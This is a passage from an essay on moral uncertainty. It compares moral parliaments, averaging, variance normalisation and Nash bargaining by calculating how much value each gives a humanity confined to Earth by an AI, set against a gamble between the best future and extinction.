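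The delegates do all this believing that *proportional-chances voting* will decide the outcome, meaning a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord prefer this to majority voting because under majority rule a bloc of 51 of the 100 delegates can ignore the rest. When every vote changes the odds, even a bloc of 90 has a reason to make concessions to the other ten. But a real lottery could pick an option that almost every delegate rejects, so the person instead does whatever got the most votes, without the delegates knowing. Bostrom's 2009 proposal included the same trick.

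Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and enjoys them in that order. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter but clams do not, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always forbidden. Her favourite theory recommends the pie. Of 100 delegates, sixty would strongly object to the pie, ten to the clams and none to the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on curry, though they concede that the example is too loosely specified to prove it.

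Unlike My Favourite Theory, the parliament gives the same answer whether theories that agree are counted as one or several, because sixty delegates who want the same thing cast sixty votes either way. Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament resists fanaticism, since a theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence, even if every choice has enormous stakes on that theory.

### The vote on the reservation

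Newberry and Ord's rules can be applied to a humanity confined to Earth, a case they do not discuss. Suppose the delegates must choose between certain confinement and a gamble that yields the best future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Bounded delegates back confinement whenever p is below 0.8, while linear delegates back the gamble whenever p is above 10⁻²².

If the option with the most votes wins, the larger bloc decides, so a two-theory parliament without trading gives the same shares as My Favourite Theory. The share is 0.8 with 51 bounded delegates and 10⁻²² with 51 linear ones.

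A genuine proportional lottery has no switching point. With even credences and p = 0.5, it gives a 50% chance of the reservation, a 25% chance of the best future and a 25% chance of extinction. With one linear delegate in a hundred, the reservation wins 99% of the time. In both cases, the reservation's chance of winning is the same whether p is 0.79 or 10⁻²¹, because no delegate changes sides between those values. The lottery therefore cannot be used to identify a share of value.

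A realistic parliament would contain more than two views. Each delegate assigns the reservation her own share of value and votes for it when p is below that share. The reservation therefore wins until p reaches the share of the median delegate, when delegates are ranked by share. Suppose 40 delegates put the share at 10⁻²², 15 at 0.01, 25 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The median is 0.01, and it would stay there if the 20 most enthusiastic delegates raised their figure to 0.99, or if the 40 linear delegates lowered theirs by another twenty orders of magnitude. Majority voting cannot be fanatical in the way that averaging is, but its result can change sharply when a few delegates near the middle change their minds. If six of the 15 delegates at 0.01 moved to 0.5, the median would rise fiftyfold, to 0.5.

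The problem of ignoring stakes came up early, in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong. One participant imagined a single decision between options A and B, where A is vastly worse on one theory and a tiny bit better on a slightly more probable theory. Any parliament seems bound to choose A, which the participant thought a bad outcome. It also seemed wrong to rule out such cases, because someone might have to make one last important decision on her deathbed. The vote on the reservation has the same structure. At p = 0.79, the bounded delegates think the reservation barely better than the gamble and the linear delegates think it almost worthless, but the 51 bounded delegates are enough to pass it.

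Negotiation cannot help here, because anything that makes the gamble more likely helps one bloc and hurts the other. In a real decision, the delegates could propose a third option that both blocs might prefer, such as a future in which humans keep a few thousand galaxies. The definition of the share of value allows only two options, so it excludes the compromises that the parliament was designed to find.

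### Other ways of counting the votes

In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a Moral Parliament Tool that lets users compare several voting rules. A user fills the parliament with delegates of different worldviews, which differ over which creatures matter, how much future people count and how much risk is acceptable. The delegates divide a budget among some of 19 hypothetical charitable projects. One demonstration uses a 2019 survey of effective altruists to model their movement, with utilitarians holding about two thirds of the seats. My Favourite Theory and averaging both put the money mainly into reducing global catastrophic risks, although averaging also funded shrimp welfare. Ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the least popular option round by round, gave everything to shrimp welfare, and approval voting spread the money widely.

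The tool also shows how strongly each rule responds to stakes. When its makers multiplied the scale of a project against existential threats by ten, averaging came to favour the project but approval voting did not.

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to these rules, explains that under approval voting a delegate approves every option that gives her at least 80% of the most she could get. This figure is a default that users can change. Two other rules in the tool, Nash bargaining and a "Moral Marketplace" in which each worldview spends its own part of the budget, need something divisible. The rest can be applied to the running example:

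| Rule | Share of value, 50% credence in linear theory | Share of value, 1% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, ranked-choice or Borda voting | tie between 10⁻²² and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Approval voting, 80% threshold | tie between about 10⁻²² and 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Averaging, with the best future worth 1 on both theories | 0.4 | 0.792 |
| Maximin, on the same scale | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²² |

Borda voting scores an option by how many others each delegate ranks below and above it, so with two options it works like majority voting. The 0.64 in the approval row is 80% of 0.8. Once p reaches that level, bounded delegates approve of both options and linear delegates approve only of the gamble, so a single linear delegate can decide the result. The figure depends more on the approval threshold than on ethics. Maximin ranks options by the lowest score any theory gives them. Because the linear theory gives the reservation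 almost nothing, even a tiny credence in that theory is decisive, which makes maximin more fanatical here than averaging on the same scale.

Newberry and Ord point out that averaging is a kind of parliament that uses *range voting*, in which delegates score each option and are not allowed to bargain or vote strategically. Choosing the units then amounts to deciding what scores the delegates may give.

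### Trading votes

Stakes matter again once the delegates have several issues to settle. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a formula of John Nash's to make the parliament precise. In one of its examples, Jenny is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Utilitarian delegates care mostly about the money, and common-sense delegates care mostly about the killing. If she settles the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she settles them together, each side can concede the issue it cares less about, so she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. That outcome scores 9 under both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10.

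Linear delegates in a parliament deciding on the reservation would trade away their votes on a person's diet, career and duties to her parents. On their theory, these have almost no value compared with the reachable universe, except where they affect humanity's chances of reaching the stars. Small concessions would satisfy the egoists in Bostrom's example, but not the bounded delegates. At p = 0.5, the bounded delegates would lose 0.3 of the value of the best future by accepting the gamble, and no number of concessions on those other matters would make up for that.

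The linear delegates can make a better offer, because on their theory it hardly matters whether humanity survives on a reservation or dies out, while on the bounded theory that difference is most of what matters. Suppose a foundation has two grants to make, and each can go to either a *mercy* project or a *control* project. A mercy project turns one percentage point of extinction risk into a one-point chance of the reservation. A control project turns a smaller part of that risk into a chance of the best future, 0.7 points for the first grant and 0.1 for the second. These two choices are the urn comparisons at p = 0.7 and p = 0.1, with the probabilities divided by a hundred.

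With fifty delegates on each side and no trading, each side has a 50% chance of winning each grant. In hundredths of the best future's value, the linear delegates expect 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4, and the bounded delegates expect 0.75 + 0.45 = 1.2. If they agree to fund control with the first grant and mercy with the second, the linear delegates get 0.7 and the bounded delegates get 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. Both groups are better off, and the parliament now gives the reservation a share between 0.1 and 0.7.

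The imaginary lottery works badly for small minorities, however. If one linear delegate faces 99 bounded ones, she could offer her vote on the second grant for six of theirs on the first. If the lottery were real, both sides would gain. The bounded delegates would lose 6 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.006 on the first grant and gain 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 on the second. But the foundation funds whichever option gets the most votes, so mercy wins the first grant by 93 to 7 and she gets nothing. A participant in the 2014 discussion noticed this flaw. A small enough minority never wins a vote between two fixed options, however much it cares.

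She does better when there are many grants and the delegates agree on a single cutoff t, with all of them voting for control when it moves more than t points and for mercy otherwise. Suppose the control projects are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 points, and let c be the credence in the linear theory. Linear delegates prefer the agreement to a separate lottery on every grant if t is below 0.8 × √(1 − c), and bounded delegates prefer it if t is above 0.8 × (1 − √c). For both groups to prefer it, the cutoff must fall between 0.23 and 0.57 with even credences, and between 0.72 and just under 0.80 with 1% credence in the linear theory. The cutoff is the reservation's share of value, so this parliament gives considerable weight to humanity's survival on Earth and some to the rest of the universe.

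These figures depend on which grants are available. If every control project moves between 0 and 0.1 points, the cutoff for someone evenly torn falls between about 0.05 and 0.07, even though her credences and both theories are unchanged. Bostrom acknowledged in a comment that he had not defined how the parliament's agenda is set. One suggestion in the 2014 discussion was to have delegates bargain before they know which decisions will arise. That would let linear delegates trade everything else for the decisions about the stars, but someone would still have to say which decisions are possible and how likely each is.

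### Choosing an option and valuing an outcome

A parliament chooses between options, and it is not obvious that its choices reflect any consistent view of how good each outcome is. Suppose the delegates also consider a poor but free world, in which people on Earth govern themselves but live in hardship. There are three equal blocs, with these shares of value:

| Bloc | Reservation | Poor but free world |
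|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Majority votes against the urn give the reservation a share of 0.5 and the poor but free world a share of 0.3, the median in each case. But if the delegates choose directly between the two worlds, the first and second blocs prefer the poor but free one. Adding a third option, a gamble with a 40% chance of the best future, makes the majority preferences circular. The reservation beats the gamble, the gamble beats the poor but free world, and the poor but free world beats the reservation, each by two blocs to one.

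Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major theoretical defect. The cycles can also lead a person through a series of separate decisions that is worse, on every theory she finds credible, than another series she could have chosen. Putting every decision of her life before the parliament at once would remove the problem, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord add that cycles are almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism, since the only alternative is timidity. Expected-value aggregation has no cycles once the units are fixed, and it gives every outcome a value that does not depend on the agenda.

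## 2014 to 2020: putting theories on a common scale by their variance

When averaging takes its units from what theories imply about a single life, the linear theory almost entirely determines the result. A person could still average but choose the units so that no theory counts for more than her credence in it warrants. MacAskill worked on this idea in his 2014 doctoral thesis and later defended it with colleagues in two 2020 works, the article *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord) and the book *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord).

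Both rely on a principle of *equal say*, which holds that two theories with equal credence should in some sense have equal influence over what the person does. The rescaling comes before the weighting by credence, so a theory with 1% credence still counts for much less than one with 99%.

The article illustrates what goes wrong without such a principle. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views are matched in the natural way, by assuming that they agree on the value of a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

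### Three ways to rescale

Ted Lockhart proposed the best-known rule in a book published in 2000. He called it the *Principle of Equity among Moral Theories*, and it treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. This is *range normalisation*. A close relative, *extinction-to-best normalisation*, fixes extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every theory. *Variance normalisation* uses all the outcomes and makes their values equally spread out on every theory. If V(x) is the value of outcome x on some theory, the rescaled values are:

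| Method | Rescaled value of x |
|---|---|
| Range | (V(x) − V(worst)) ÷ (V(best) − V(worst)) |
| Extinction-to-best | (V(x) − V(extinction)) ÷ (V(best future) − V(extinction)) |
| Variance | (V(x) − μ) ÷ σ |

Here μ is the theory's average value and σ its standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread. To calculate them, one has to give each outcome a weight m(x), with the weights adding up to 1:

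μ = Σ m(x) × V(x)

σ² = Σ m(x) × (V(x) − μ)²

The variance is σ², so theories with equal variances also have equal standard deviations. A theory that rates everything equally good has σ = 0 and cannot be rescaled to match the others, but it also never affects a choice.

In the running example, extinction is the worst outcome, so range normalisation and extinction-to-best normalisation are the same. Both give the reservation a share of 0.40 with even credences and 0.79 with 1% credence in the linear theory, the same figures as setting the two theories' highest values equal.

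They differ if a future can be worse than extinction. Suppose there is also a *worst future*, full of suffering, with value −1 on the linear theory and −99 on the bounded theory, which can limit how good a future is without limiting how bad it is. The range from worst to best is now 2 units on the linear theory and 100 on the bounded theory. After range normalisation, the step from extinction to the best future is worth 0.5 on the linear theory and 0.01 on the bounded one. The reservation's share at even credences falls from 0.40 to about 0.016, although neither the reservation nor the gamble involves any risk of the worst future.

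### The case for variance

Critics of Lockhart's rule thought it was arbitrary to equalise the distance between the best and worst options. Andrew Sepielli asked why we shouldn't instead equalise the distance between the best option and the average. Amartya Sen had made a similar point about comparing people's preferences, and his alternative amounts to equalising the distance between the average and the worst option.

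MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that equal say can settle the matter. They imagine two theories that are mirror images, one on which a few options are terrible and the rest are about equally good, and one on which a few are wonderful and the rest are about equally bad. They argue that these theories should have the same influence, but Sepielli's alternative gives more influence to the one with rare terrible options, and Sen's gives more to the one with rare wonderful options.

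Range normalisation treats the mirror images alike but fails in another case. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that divides acts into permitted and forbidden, with hardly any differences within either group. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories' ranges are made equal, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. She would therefore have to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

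Variance normalisation avoids this because the absolutist theory puts nearly all options at one of two extremes. Its standard deviation is therefore large compared with its range, and dividing by it shrinks the gap between lying and not lying. The utilitarian theory puts most options close together and a few very far away, so its standard deviation is small compared with its range, and its gaps grow. The same property matters for the reservation, because the linear theory puts nearly every outcome close to zero and the best future very far away.

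The article then gives two general arguments. The first treats a theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. If the coordinates are the values of extinction, the reservation and the best future, the linear theory is the point (0, 0, 1), ignoring the 10⁻²², and the bounded theory is (0, 0.8, 1). A theory on which all options are equally good lies on the line through (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and has no influence on any decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from that line.

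Every coordinate of the nearest point on the line equals the theory's average. The nearest point is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for the linear theory, at a distance of 0.816, and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) for the bounded theory, at a distance of 0.748. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving the theories equal say means giving them equal variance. Here the bounded theory must be scaled up by about 9% relative to the linear one.

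That result assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each coordinate, as when walking along a grid of streets, the same reasoning leads to equalising the average distance from the median option. If distance is only the largest single difference, it leads back to range normalisation. The article argues for straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but acknowledges that this choice is not obviously correct.

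The second argument borrows the idea of *voting power*, a voter's chance of deciding an election when nothing is known about the other votes. Suppose a person's credence in some theory rises by a tiny amount, and consider two options, A and B, that differ in value by d on that theory. The rise shifts the gap between the averaged scores of A and B by an amount proportional to d. A larger shift reverses more close comparisons, so the chance that the order of A and B reverses is also proportional to d. If it reverses, the chosen option is better by d according to that theory. The expected gain is therefore proportional to d², and the average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance. So a small increase in credence produces the same expected gain for every theory only if all the theories have the same variance.

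The proof assumes that each decision involves finitely many options. It also assumes that the person begins in a state of ignorance about which theories she will find credible. In this state, swapping the labels of the options changes nothing and no pattern of scores is ruled out. The chance that an option is available must not depend on which others are, and the theories' gains must be measured in the same units used to make the decision. Counting only the chance of reversing a decision, and not the size of the gain, would give a different rule, which equalises the average difference between two randomly chosen options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the size of the gain should count, since losing a decision about a pinprick matters less than losing one about a million lives.

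They conclude that variance normalisation is the best method of its kind because it is the only one that both arguments support. But Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the three of them, wrote in a forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, that the joint work had in a certain sense failed because no normalisation clearly stood out.

### The reservation on the variance scale

Neither work discusses a humanity confined to Earth, so the arithmetic here is this report's own. It simplifies the article's method, which measures variance over the options a person might face, most of them mundane. The calculation below measures it over final outcomes instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a version that uses outcomes.

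With a weight of one third on each of extinction, the reservation and the best future, the linear theory has a standard deviation of 0.471 and the bounded theory one of 0.432. The step from extinction to the best future is therefore worth 1 ÷ 0.471 = 2.12 on the linear theory and 1 ÷ 0.432 = 2.31 on the bounded one. The reservation is worth 0.8 × 2.31 = 1.85 more than extinction on the bounded theory and practically nothing more on the linear one. With even credences, its share of value is

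p = (0.5 × 1.85) ÷ (0.5 × 2.12 + 0.5 × 2.31) = 0.42.

With 1% credence in the linear theory, p is 0.79. This is almost the same as the corresponding extinction-to-best figure, so a reader could easily conclude that variance normalisation restores the case for the reservation.

But equal weights imply that the best future is as typical an outcome as extinction. If it is rare, with weights of 0.3 for extinction, 0.69 for the reservation and 0.01 for the best future, the share at even credences falls to 0.17. If its weight is one in a million, and the reservation has the rest of the 0.7, the share falls to 0.002.

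The reason is simple. Let w be the weight of the best future. On the linear theory, the best future is worth 1 and everything else is worth about 0, so the average value is w and the average of the squared values is also w. The variance is w − w², and for small w the standard deviation is close to √w. After rescaling, the step from extinction to the best future is worth

1 ÷ √(w × (1 − w)) ≈ 1 ÷ √w,

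which is about 10 when w is 0.01 and 1,000 when w is one in a million. On the bounded theory, the same step is worth about 2.7 in both cases, because most of the variation on that theory lies between extinction and the reservation. At even credences and small w, the share is therefore roughly 2.2 × √w, and making the best future a hundred times rarer makes the reservation's share about ten times smaller.

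| Weights: extinction, reservation, best future | Share, 50% credence in linear theory | Share, 1% credence |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 0.3, 0.69, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 0.3, 0.6999, 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.3, 0.699999, 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

The third row is a natural one to consider because Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which leaves a one in ten thousand chance of a future at least as good. Their definition concerns how probable futures are, not the weights that variance normalisation needs, but it suggests that a weight as high as a third would be very odd.

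Someone with 1% credence in the linear theory is much better protected than someone evenly split, but not completely protected. The share falls to 0.4, half of 0.8, when w is about one in 73,000. At that weight, the linear theory's larger stakes exactly offset its lower credence.

The result depends on how rare extinction is, as well as how rare the best future is. If the two are equally rare, with weights of 0.01 each and 0.98 for the reservation, the step from extinction to the reservation is also unusual, and the bounded theory gains influence. The share at even credences is then 0.44. The reservation does badly only when a near-best use of the universe is much rarer than extinction.

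The rival methods can be applied to the same numbers. At even credences they give:

| Method | Equal weights | Best future 0.01 | Best future one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-to-best, or range | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best minus average (Sepielli) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Variance | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Average difference between two options | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.000005 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.000003 |
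| Average minus worst (Sen) | 0.29 | 0.014 | 0.0000014 |

Six reasonable-looking rules nearly agree when the weights are equal, but differ by a factor of several hundred thousand when the best future is rare. The two rules that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider the closest competitors to variance give the reservation an even smaller share than variance does, because their measures of the linear theory's spread shrink in proportion to w, while its standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to √w. Only the rules that depend directly on the best future, regardless of how typical it is, leave the reservation with a large share at every weight.

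### Where the weights come from

Weighting outcomes by their probability, the obvious choice, makes the weights change as people learn. Suppose a person gives the best future a weight of 1%, then becomes convinced that nobody will manage to control advanced AI and lowers the weight to one in a million. Her share for the reservation at even credences would drop from 0.17 to 0.002. She would now accept an enormous risk of extinction for a small chance of the best future, which she has just decided is almost unattainable, even though she has learned nothing new about ethics.

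MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject current probabilities for a related reason. If the scale shifted with each new piece of evidence, a person could choose an option knowing that she would then wish she had chosen another. They propose using her *fundamental prior* instead, the credences she would have before any evidence, which never change. But it isn't clear how anyone would find out what these credences are. On one view of probability, a prior is just a psychological fact about a person, so two people with identical ethical beliefs could disagree about the reservation by a factor of a hundred without either making a mistake. On another view, rationality constrains the prior, but the article doesn't specify how.

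Some weighting is unavoidable, because without it the result would depend on how finely one divides up the outcomes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show this with two theories that give four options the values 18, 16, 6, 0 and 10, 4, 4, 22. Both sets have an average of 10 and a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two morally equivalent options and each counts as one, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2 and the theories need rescaling. The same would happen to the reservation if someone listed ten ways for humanity to go extinct as separate outcomes. With twelve equally weighted outcomes instead of three, the share at even credences falls from 0.42 to 0.36. If the ten ways divide extinction's original weight of one third, the share stays at 0.42.

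The division problem can therefore be solved, but verdicts still depend on which outcomes are in the list. Adding an outcome that is not among the choices can change the verdict on those that are, as adding the worst future did under range normalisation. Armstrong points out that every normalisation has this defect unless it lets a single theory dictate the verdict or recommends options that every theory ranks as worse.

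A person could avoid thinking about remote outcomes by considering only the options in front of her. Lockhart's rule worked this way. Such methods are called *narrow*, while *broad* methods use one scale for every decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for broad methods, and their argument has a consequence for the reservation. When a decision has just two options, a narrow method always rescales the gap between them to the same size on every theory. The result then depends only on which option is better on each theory, so the method picks the option with more credence behind it.

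The urn comparison that defines the share of value has only two options, the certain reservation and the gamble, so narrow variance normalisation gives the same answers as My Favourite Theory. The figures of 0.42 and 0.17 require first fixing the scale over a wider set of outcomes.

In a choice between two options, the larger share of credence always wins, so narrow methods can produce cycles, as a moral parliament can. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord doubt that cyclical choices always leave a person open to exploitation, and they tentatively prefer the narrow version. Their reason is that a person can at least roughly list the options she faces but has no idea where any of them ranks among all conceivable options. The article, which shares two authors with the book, has an answer to this problem, which is that it describes what makes a decision right, not a procedure anyone could follow. Judging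 how good a permanent reservation would be requires the broad version, which nobody knows how to calculate.

### What the theories themselves imply about stakes

Variance normalisation uses only the pattern of numbers a theory assigns, not what the numbers are about. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote much of a later chapter to arguing that no such method can be a correct account of how theories compare. They consider two kinds of utilitarianism that agree about humans, but only the second also counts animals. It seems obvious that saving a person is equally valuable on both. Suppose the options are an empty world, a world with 100 people, and a world with 100 people and 800 animals, where each animal matters half as much as a person. The best world is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second, so range normalisation, applied across all options, makes a human life worth a fifth as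 much on the second theory as on the first. Equalising the variance has a similar effect.

The distortion is much bigger in the running example. With equal weights, saving humanity from extinction by putting it on a reservation is worth 1.85 on the bounded theory and about 2 × 10⁻²² on the linear one, although both theories can be valuing the same happy people. Variance normalisation makes the two values equal if the best future has no weight, because the only variation left on either theory is between extinction and the reservation. The scales then match at Earth, as they did under Greaves and Ord's content-based method, and the share at even credences is 2 × 10⁻²², the content-based figure. The weight would have to be well under 10⁻⁴⁴ for this to happen, but it shows that the share the method gives depends on the weight of the best future, and can be anything from about 0.4 down to almost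 nothing.

Another objection concerns theories on which little matters. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine a man, Meursault, who stops believing in the value of art, then in duties to other people, and finally in the value of his own happiness. It is natural to say that he thinks there is less and less at stake. On variance normalisation, though, the total stakes stay the same until his last step, because each time he gives something up, what is left becomes more important. The stakes then drop to zero when he comes to believe that nothing matters.

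The method also cannot represent the difference between two theories that agree on every ranking and ratio but differ in how much is at stake. In one of the book's examples, Sophie believes that the welfare of her family and friends has extra value because of her relationship with them, then comes to think that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might conclude that her family matters less than she had thought, or that strangers matter more, because she is related to all of humanity in the way she had thought she was related only to her family. If she is certain of either view, she makes the same choices. But it seems reasonable for her to regard the second view as having higher stakes, and variance normalisation removes that difference.

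The defence of variance normalisation depends on its purpose, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three possibilities. It might describe how theories really compare. It might be a rule for decisions that deliberately departs from the real comparison, so that theories with enormous stakes don't get their way too often. Or it might provide a common scale for theories that cannot be compared at all. The objections above are aimed at the first purpose, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on it. The book adopts the third. If there is no fact about how two theories compare, there is no fact about which has higher stakes, so a scale that treats them alike cannot misrepresent them.

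So it matters whether the linear and bounded theories can be compared. In some cases comparison seems hopeless. The book considers utilitarianism and *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and supposes that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. Giving nine more years to a 16-year-old is then worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism. Giving nine more years to a 64-year-old is worth about 0.54 on prioritarianism and still 9 on utilitarianism. If the theories are scaled to agree on the value of treating one patient, they disagree about the other, and there is no obvious reason to base the scale on either patient.

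The linear and bounded theories have a version of this problem, because the result depends on which star system one uses to match them. Matching the scales at the value of the tenth system instead of the first makes the bounded theory's stakes about 180 million times larger, but the reservation's share at even credences is still only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The share gets near 0.4 only if one matches the theories at the scale of the whole universe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this makes the verdict depend on how large the universe happens to be. Being unsure which match is right also differs from there being no right match. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that someone who is unsure should spread her credence over the possible matches, but acknowledge that overpowering remains a worry.

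Someone who accepts that reasoning can apply variance normalisation to the reservation only for the second purpose, to deliberately limit the influence of high stakes. Sepielli objects that fairness is owed to people, not theories, so if much more is at stake on one theory than on another, the numbers should reflect it. The best reply is that the person is protecting her own judgment, because she does not want to stake humanity's survival on a theory she thinks is probably false. At 1% credence in the linear theory, variance normalisation protects her at most of the weights above, but at a weight of one in a million it would still have her trade the certain survival of humanity for a one-in-five chance of the best future.

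## 2019 to 2025: bargaining between theories and dividing resources by credence

Variance normalisation puts theories on a common scale so that a person can average over them, but bargaining does not need one. A buyer and a seller can agree on the price of a house as long as each knows which prices are better for them than walking away. Neither has to compare their satisfaction with the other's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this idea to moral uncertainty, keeping the bargaining from Bostrom's moral parliament but leaving out the voting.

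### Credence as bargaining power

In their model, an imaginary player represents each theory. Her preferences match what the theory implies, and the gambles it favours show how strong they are, as in the urn comparison. If the players reach no deal, the outcome is the *disagreement point*. A player's gain from an option is its value on her theory minus the value of the disagreement point on the same theory, and she rejects any option that makes her gain negative. With two theories, the solution is the option that maximises

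(gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2).

Each additional theory adds another factor. John Nash derived the version without exponents in 1950. The exponents set each theory's bargaining power according to our credence in it, which makes this the *asymmetric* Nash solution.

Multiplying all the linear theory's numbers by a million multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. There is therefore no need to match the two theories' scales, a choice that decided the result under averaging. Counting a theory once with 40% credence or twice with 20% each also gives the same result, because the exponents add up.

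Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. On a logarithmic scale, going from a millionth to a thousandth counts as much as going from a thousandth to one, so the method avoids options that leave any theory with almost nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options and a disagreement point worth 0 on both theories. Option A is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option B is worth 0 and 1, and option C is worth 0.7 on both. If credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%, the solution is option C, although neither theory ranks it first.

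### The reservation with extinction as the fallback

None of the writers discussed in this section calculates a share of value for a humanity confined by an AI, so the figures for the reservation are this report's own calculations.

The urn comparison has two options, the certain reservation and a chance p of the best future. Let extinction be the disagreement point and c the credence in the linear theory. The gamble's gain is p on both theories, so its product is p^c × p^(1−c) = p. The reservation's share of value is the p that equals the reservation's own product:

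p = (10⁻²²)^c × 0.8^(1−c).

The share is the geometric mean of 10⁻²² and 0.8, weighted by credence. At 1% credence in the linear theory, it is about 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. Each further percentage point of credence in the linear theory cuts the remaining share by about 40%. The share is 0.005 at 10% credence and 9 × 10⁻¹² at 50%.

The size of the universe now matters much less for someone almost convinced that value has a ceiling. At 1% credence that it has none, the share is 0.55 if 10⁻²² is replaced with 10⁻¹⁶, the fraction that follows from Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, and 0.35 if it is replaced with 10⁻³⁶, the fraction for simulated humans. Under averaging with the scales matched at Earth, moving from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻³⁶ would divide the share by 10²⁰.

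A weakness of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes it zero. Suppose a person gives one chance in a million to a theory on which life under an AI's control is no better than extinction. The reservation's mean is then zero, so she should prefer any chance of the best future, however small. A theory she almost entirely rejects has decided her choice, which she hoped bargaining would prevent.

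So far she has had to choose one option or the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries between options. The solution is then the certain reservation if p is small enough, the gamble if p is large enough, and a lottery over the two if p is in between.

| Credence in linear theory | Share without lotteries | Certain reservation if p is below | Certain gamble if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
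| 50% | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.792 |

The last two columns repeat figures from averaging. The shares 2 × 10⁻²² and 10⁻²⁰ result from matching the two scales at Earth, and 0.4 and 0.792 from matching them at the best future. They recur because, close to any option, maximising the Nash product amounts to averaging in units that make that option's gain the same on both theories. Those units match the theories at Earth if the option is the reservation, and at the best future if it is the gamble. So when lotteries are available, the two positions in the old dispute about units give the two ends of a range, and almost every realistic gamble falls inside it. With even credences and p = 0.1, for example, the solution gives the reservation a 43% chance.

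### What happens if there is no deal

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would happen if they failed to agree, such as a strike or a failed sale. Bargaining between moral theories is imaginary, so no such fact determines the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing the one that makes the resulting method most satisfactory, and they offer several candidates.

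One is a lottery that lets each player choose the outcome with a probability equal to the credence in her theory. In the urn comparison, this leaves the players nothing to trade. With even credences and p = 0.5, the lottery is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on the bounded theory and 0.25 on the linear theory. Raising the reservation's chance from 50% to 60% changes these figures to 0.68 and 0.20. Any change in the chances helps one player and hurts the other, so the players keep the lottery for any p between 10⁻²² and 0.8. Like the parliament's proportional lottery, it therefore cannot identify a share of value.

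Another candidate is the *anti-utopia* point, which gives each theory the lowest value it assigns to any available option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories rank two options in opposite orders, this fallback also leads to a lottery weighted by credence.

A third possibility is an outcome fixed from outside, such as whatever happens if the person does nothing. Here the share depends heavily on what that outcome is:

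| Fallback, with no lotteries as options | Share, 50% credence in linear theory | Share, 1% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.48 |
| The reservation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The gamble itself | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²² |
| The worst future (−1 on the linear theory, −99 on the bounded one) | 0.008 | 0.44 |

If the fallback is the reservation, the bounded player can refuse any gamble with p below 0.8, however little credence she represents. The linear player can likewise refuse the reservation if the fallback is the gamble. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show more generally that the Nash solution can be fanatical if the fallback is far worse on the high-credence theory and only slightly worse on the low-credence one. This is because the player representing the high-credence theory then has a weak bargaining position.

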